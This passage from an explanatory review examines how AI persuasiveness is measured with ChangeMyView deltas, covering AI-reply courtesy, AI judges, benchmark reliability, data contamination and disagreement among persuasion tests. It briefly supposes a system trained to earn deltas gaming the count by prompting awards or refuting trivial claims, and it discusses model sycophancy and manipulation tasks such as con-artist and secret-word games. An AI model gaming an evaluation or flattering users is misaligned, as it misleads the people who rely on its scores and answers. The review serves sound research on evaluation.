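So about one in seven OPs who hadn't changed their minds would have to give the AI a delta anyway. It's hard to believe that good manners alone could cause that on a forum where most polite replies earn no delta. Readiness to award deltas, timing and deleted posts may have widened the gap, but some of it probably reflects more changed minds.

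### Does AI politeness break the ranking?

Dönmez and Falenska used the same kind of software as Monti and colleagues to label the social intent of each reply. Nearly every AI reply expressed "trust", often by opening with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective". Among human replies that had earned deltas, trust was the second least common of the nine labels. The odds of expressing support were about 6.5 times as high for AI replies as for these human replies, and the odds of conveying appreciation or admiration were about 2.6 times as high. AI replies were less likely to convey knowledge or similarity, the two labels most clearly associated with deltas in the human data.

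Such courtesy could raise s, f or both, so a comparison between AI and human replies is exposed to it.

Courtesy distorts a comparison between AI systems less, because their replies were so similar in tone. All three models in the study, built by different companies, expressed trust almost every time. If every system's replies are equally courteous, courtesy raises s and f for all of them and their ranking stays the same. But GPT-3.5-turbo was more likely than the winning human replies to match a post's own tone of support, knowledge or similarity, while the other two tended to do so less.

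The study measured no deltas for AI replies, so it can't quantify any of this. It is also unclear whether readers respond to courtesy, since the crowdworkers preferred the AI reply about equally often whether the human reply beside it relied on trust or on knowledge. The three models are also several generations old. Developers can now make a model blunt or flattering with a line of instructions, so two current systems may differ in manner far more than these did.

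The risk grows if a developer trains a system to earn deltas. Training would reward anything that raises the delta rate, including a higher s or f with no change in c. A system might learn to end each reply by mentioning that the rules ask for a delta even after a small change. It might also learn to refute the least important claim in a post, which would raise c because the OP's view really would have changed. The ranking would then be correct about how many people changed their views but could still be wrong about which system changed those views more.

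Researchers could reduce the problem by having one model rewrite every system's argument in the same tone before posting it, which should make s and f more similar across systems. They could also collect private ratings from a random sample of consenting OPs and use them to estimate s and f for each system. That sample would need to be large. If 8% of OPs change their minds, a sample of 500 would contain about 40 who did, and an s of 0.7 estimated from 40 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With that much error, the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 that put system B ahead would be hard to detect.

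## Archived deltas as an answer key for AI judges

Posting AI arguments on the live forum takes months and, as the Zurich study showed, can cause an outcry. Old threads are easier to use. A researcher gives a language model an archived post and one of the replies, asks whether the reply changed the OP's view, and checks the answer against whether the OP awarded that reply a delta. A model that does well could then judge new AI-written arguments that no OP has read.

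In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-v3.2 score archived ChangeMyView dialogues on a nine-point scale for how far the challenger had influenced the OP. The scores almost perfectly separated dialogues with a delta from those without one (AUC 0.96). The team then had ten AI models argue with simulated OPs and used the same judge to score the models. GPT-5.1 came first, with an average score of 6.1.

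But the archived dialogues included the OP's last message, and an OP who has changed their mind usually says so there. The task was therefore often to recognise a concession, which is much easier than predicting one. When the researchers removed that message and had a simulated OP write a replacement, the AUC fell to 0.67, or to 0.61 if the simulation had no description of the person it was imitating. Every OP in the benchmark's debates is simulated, so these lower figures are a better guide to how reliable its scores are.

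### Eight models and 3,016 pairs

A harder test is to show a model only the post and the reply. Chen, Chen and Li ran one in August 2026 for *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*. They took 2,262 posts from Tan and colleagues' dataset where a direct reply had earned a delta without further discussion. They paired each of these replies with a randomly chosen direct reply that had earned no delta on the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs.

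Eight models then judged the replies one at a time. In the first-person version, the model played the OP and decided whether the reply had changed its view. In the third-person version, the model predicted, as an outside observer, whether the OP's view had changed.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of replies on which the model's answer matches the record, and p_e is the share that would match by chance, given how often the model says yes and how often OPs gave deltas. A kappa of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because half of these replies had earned a delta, p_e is 0.5 however often a model says yes, and kappa reduces to the formula used earlier for picking the winner of a pair:

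κ = 2 × accuracy − 1

In the first-person version, kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The worst model was therefore right about 54% of the time and the best about 59%. Stronger models released since then might do better.

### How the prompt changes the verdict

The models were wrong about equally often but in different ways. The table shows each of the two kinds of error as a share of all judgments, and the other two columns can be calculated from these shares.

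| Model and prompt | Judged persuasive | Said no, but a delta followed | Said yes, but none followed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, first person | 33% | 30.9% | 13.4% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, first person | 50% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, first person | 80% | 8.0% | 37.6% | 54% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, third person | 20% | 38.2% | 8.6% | 53% |

Gemini accepted four in five replies when prompted to take the OP's role and one in five when prompted as an observer, but its accuracy hardly changed. All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers. Chen, Chen and Li connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is addressing them. People tend to err the other way, thinking others are easier to persuade than they are.

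Random error doesn't explain these shifts, because seven of the eight models gave mostly the same answers when the researchers ran the first-person test three times. So if a judge estimates that an AI system would persuade 60% of OPs, that number may depend mainly on the prompt's wording. Comparing two systems under the same prompt is safer.

### New vocabulary helps with people and hurts with models

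The researchers also compared the replies that OPs gave deltas with the replies that the models rated persuasive. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both OPs and models. The results differed for replies that used words not found in the post, which the researchers measured as one minus the share of words that the post and reply have in common. Each standard deviation increase in this measure was associated with 15% higher odds of a delta from the OP but 9% lower odds that a model would rate the reply persuasive.

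The human result fits the earlier finding that winning replies share fewer of their words with the post. An AI judge with the opposite preference would score arguments lower because they introduce something new, which is often what an OP wants.

Some of the other differences are less certain. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of OPs and 24% of models on average, but there were only about 60 such replies. Bullet points and numbered lists had a statistically significant effect only on the models, even though the estimates were almost the same (odds ratios of 1.05 for models and 1.06 for people). The researchers had eight model verdicts for every human one, which makes small effects easier to detect for the models.

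### Poor judges or unpredictable posters?

Low agreement between AI judges and archived deltas could mean that the models misjudge what persuades people. It could also mean that an OP's decision to award a delta depends too much on their history, mood and patience for anyone to predict it from the text. Freeborn and colleagues, whose models predicted deltas poorly, call the award an "idiosyncratic" signal.

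The models agreed with one another more than with OPs. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and Chen, Chen and Li take this as a sign that language models share a way of judging that differs from people's. But unpredictable OPs would produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all replies look strong and half look weak, and OPs give deltas to 60% of the strong-looking replies and 40% of the weak-looking ones. Two judges who can always tell which is which would always agree with each other (κ = 1), but each would match the OPs only 60% of the time (κ = 0.2), which is the best anyone could do from the text.

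The result for new vocabulary is better evidence of misjudgment by the models. Random variation among OPs would weaken the link between new vocabulary and deltas, but it wouldn't give the models a preference in the opposite direction. The effect is small, though, and can explain only a little of the error.

A human baseline would help separate the explanations. If people who read the same post and reply predict deltas no better than the models do, then the kappa of 0.178 is little evidence of a weakness specific to AI. Chen, Chen and Li didn't ask any human outsiders to make these predictions.

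### How well human outsiders predict deltas

In *Persuasive Influence Detection*, Hidey and McKeown (2018) showed crowdworkers 200 ChangeMyView threads, each with one argument that had earned a delta and one that hadn't. Three workers per thread judged whether the OP would find each argument convincing, then ranked the two. They had to spend at least five minutes on a thread and justify every answer. The researchers compared the workers' majority vote with the predictions of a neural network they had trained on earlier threads.

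Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, tested several ways of picking the winner in 800 pairs from Tan and colleagues' data. Guessing would score 50% in every row of the table.

| Who or what predicted | Task | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight language models, first person | One reply at a time | 54–59% | Chen, Chen and Li |
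| Crowdworkers | One argument at a time | 57.1% | Hidey and McKeown |
| Network trained on past deltas | One argument at a time | 63.0% | Hidey and McKeown |
| Crowdworkers | Pairs | 54.8% (doubtful) | Hidey and McKeown |
| Network trained on past deltas | Pairs | 72.0% | Hidey and McKeown |
| AI judge with no training on deltas | Pairs | 56.9% | Arnaudo and colleagues |
| Reply length alone | Pairs | 59.3% | Arnaudo and colleagues |
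| Tan and colleagues' language features | Pairs | 63.8% | Arnaudo and colleagues |

The crowdworkers, judging one argument at a time, reached a kappa of about 0.14, which is within the range of the eight models. The comparison is rough because the crowdworkers read everything the challenger had written in the exchange, while the models saw a single reply, and because the 57.1%, with 400 verdicts, has a margin of error of about five points.

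The crowdworkers' reported accuracy on pairs is doubtful because it conflicts with the paper's breakdown by topic. Weighted by the number of threads, their accuracy on the seven listed topics averages about 69%. Those topics cover 91.5% of the threads, so even if the workers had got every other pair wrong, their overall accuracy would be 63%. If 69% is closer to the truth, outsiders comparing two arguments side by side do much better than the AI judge that Arnaudo and colleagues tested.

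For *In Opinion Holders' Shoes*, Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020) had 29 US military reservists rate the persuasiveness of every comment in 72 discussions from 1 to 5. The average ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 with deltas, but only 3% of the comments had earned a delta, and a correlation with such a rare event can't easily be high. The AUC was 0.77, so a comment with a delta usually had a higher rating than one without. However, the comments included the OPs' own answers and brief asides, which are easier to rule out than a serious rival argument. The reservists also favoured long comments, and they agreed with one another only moderately (0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

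Both explanations seem partly right. People struggle with the task too, and even the trained network got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong. But past deltas contain patterns that untrained AI judges miss. Arnaudo and colleagues also had an AI model score each reply on 29 features, such as concrete illustrations and confrontational tone, then used past deltas to weight the features. This method picked the winner in 62.6% of pairs, about six percentage points more than asking an AI judge directly. The AI was better at describing how two replies differed than at judging which differences mattered to OPs.

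A better comparison would give people the same replies and the same two prompts that Chen, Chen and Li gave the models.

### What a reply without a delta shows

The answer key also contains errors, especially among the replies marked as failures. A delta records that the OP read the reply and chose to credit it. A reply may lack a delta because the OP never read it, or read it after another challenger had already changed their view. *Changing Views* (2019) also raises the possibility that the OP didn't award a delta the reply had earned.

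Guo and colleagues describe a thread whose OP thought that random encounters, as in the *Final Fantasy* games, were bad game design. One challenger said the feature had survived because people liked it, and the OP ignored the point. Two others argued about whether random rewards make games addictive and whether fun is subjective. A fourth challenger said that people who like gambling enjoy this sort of thing, and the OP began to concede. The first and last challengers made much the same point. The first reply would count as a failure in a dataset, even though it may have prepared the OP to accept the last one.

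Chen, Chen and Li acknowledge a related problem in their data. They counted a reply as a success only if it earned a delta directly. If the OP asked a question and gave the delta to the challenger's answer, the opening reply could still count as a failure.

We can work out how much such errors matter. Let m be the share of unawarded replies that would have persuaded the OP if the OP had read them first, and let a be the share of awarded replies that persuaded nobody. Define a judge's skill as the chance that it says yes to a persuasive reply minus the chance that it says yes to an unpersuasive one. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the record, then with equal numbers of awarded and unawarded replies

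κ = skill × (1 − a − m)

If a is 10% and m is 20%, GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 corresponds to a skill of about 0.25. For a perfect judge to score only 0.178, a and m would have to add up to 82%. Errors in the record therefore make the models look worse than they are, but are unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

The formula multiplies every judge's skill by the same number, so these errors shouldn't change which judge comes first. But they could if a program trained on the archive learned which kinds of reply OPs ignore, because it would gain accuracy without knowing any more about persuasion. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only replies that the OP answered, as Jo and colleagues did, though an OP may answer one reply and be silently persuaded by another.

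### Models that may have seen the answers

Tan and colleagues' dataset has been public since 2016, and the threads are on the open web. Companies train language models on huge amounts of web text, so a model may have been trained on a thread, including the OP's delta, before a researcher asks it to predict the outcome. Its prediction could then come partly from memorized text.

Memorizing the awards would normally raise a model's score, so it can't explain why the eight models agreed so little with OPs. Their real ability to predict deltas may be lower than their kappas suggest. Contamination is a bigger worry when a model does well or beats another by a few points, because the higher-scoring model may simply have been trained on more of Reddit.

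Testing a model on threads posted after its training data ends would prevent it from relying on memory, but newer threads can include AI-written replies. Dönmez and Falenska chose the old dataset because language models can't have written any of it. Threads from late 2024 and early 2025 include replies from the Zurich accounts, and probably from other AI accounts that nobody has identified, so a judge tested on them may be marking text by a model like itself. Researchers could test a judge on both old and new threads. If it did much better on the old ones, memory would be a likely reason.

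### Ranking new arguments with a weak judge

A judge only slightly better than chance could still rank two AI systems correctly, given enough arguments, because random errors average out. If a judge has a skill of 0.178 and System A would persuade 10 percentage points more OPs than System B, the judge would accept A's arguments only about 1.8 points more often. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 12,600 arguments from each system, by the sample-size formula used earlier for follow-up studies.

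An AI judge can read that many arguments, but a larger sample doesn't remove bias. If B writes longer replies, or stays closer to the wording of the post, the judge may accept B's arguments two percentage points more often for that reason alone. B would then rank first, and adding more arguments would only make the wrong result look more certain. Deltas have a similar weakness when one system's manner makes OPs more willing to award them.

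Researchers have also tested judges on replies written by people, which differ from AI replies in tone and structure. A judge that predicts deltas for human replies may do worse on the AI replies it is supposed to score.

### Do different tests of persuasion agree?

Even if archived deltas are a doubtful answer key, several imperfect tests might still identify the same models as persuasive. In October 2026, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie checked whether they do in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, running nine published methods on the same fifteen models. In one, the AI urges a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, it plays a con artist asking for money, tries to get another model to say a secret word, or rewrites a text to make it more persuasive. None of the nine counts deltas, and ChangeMyView isn't among the datasets the paper names.

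The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's ρ:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks under two methods and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and opposite ones −1. One method gave unstable results, so the table uses the other eight.

| Rankings compared | Average ρ |
|---|---|
| All eight methods, all fifteen models | 0.25 |
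| The same, leaving out refused or empty attempts | 0.34 |
| All eight methods, ten models run locally | 0.35 |
| All eight methods, five frontier models | 0.00 |
| Five methods that test rational persuasion | 0.56 |
| Three methods that test manipulation | 0.03 |

At a ρ of 0.25, two methods would rank a random pair of models in the same order about 58% of the time. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods. Agreement was lowest among the five frontier models, which matter most for safety decisions, although five is too few for a precise estimate.

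Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three tests of manipulation. It refused every game that involved tricking another model into saying the secret word. Scores like these depend on both how well a model persuades and whether it is willing to try.

Eight or nine methods are enough to show that these tests can't be used interchangeably. Each of the eight ranked the models fairly consistently when the researchers split its items in half, so chance is unlikely to explain why the methods disagree. But there are too few methods to establish what does. The researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the eight, and none remained statistically significant after correction for the number tried, so the split between rational persuasion and manipulation is only a plausible explanation. The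 nine are also not a random sample of published methods, since the researchers needed public code that they could run.

A judge checked against archived deltas would add another ranking, and would probably be most similar to the tests of rational persuasion. Agreement with those tests wouldn't show that the judge was right about people. Seven of the nine methods use a language model to play the person being persuaded, and Chen, Chen and Li found that models in that role respond to different things than OPs do.
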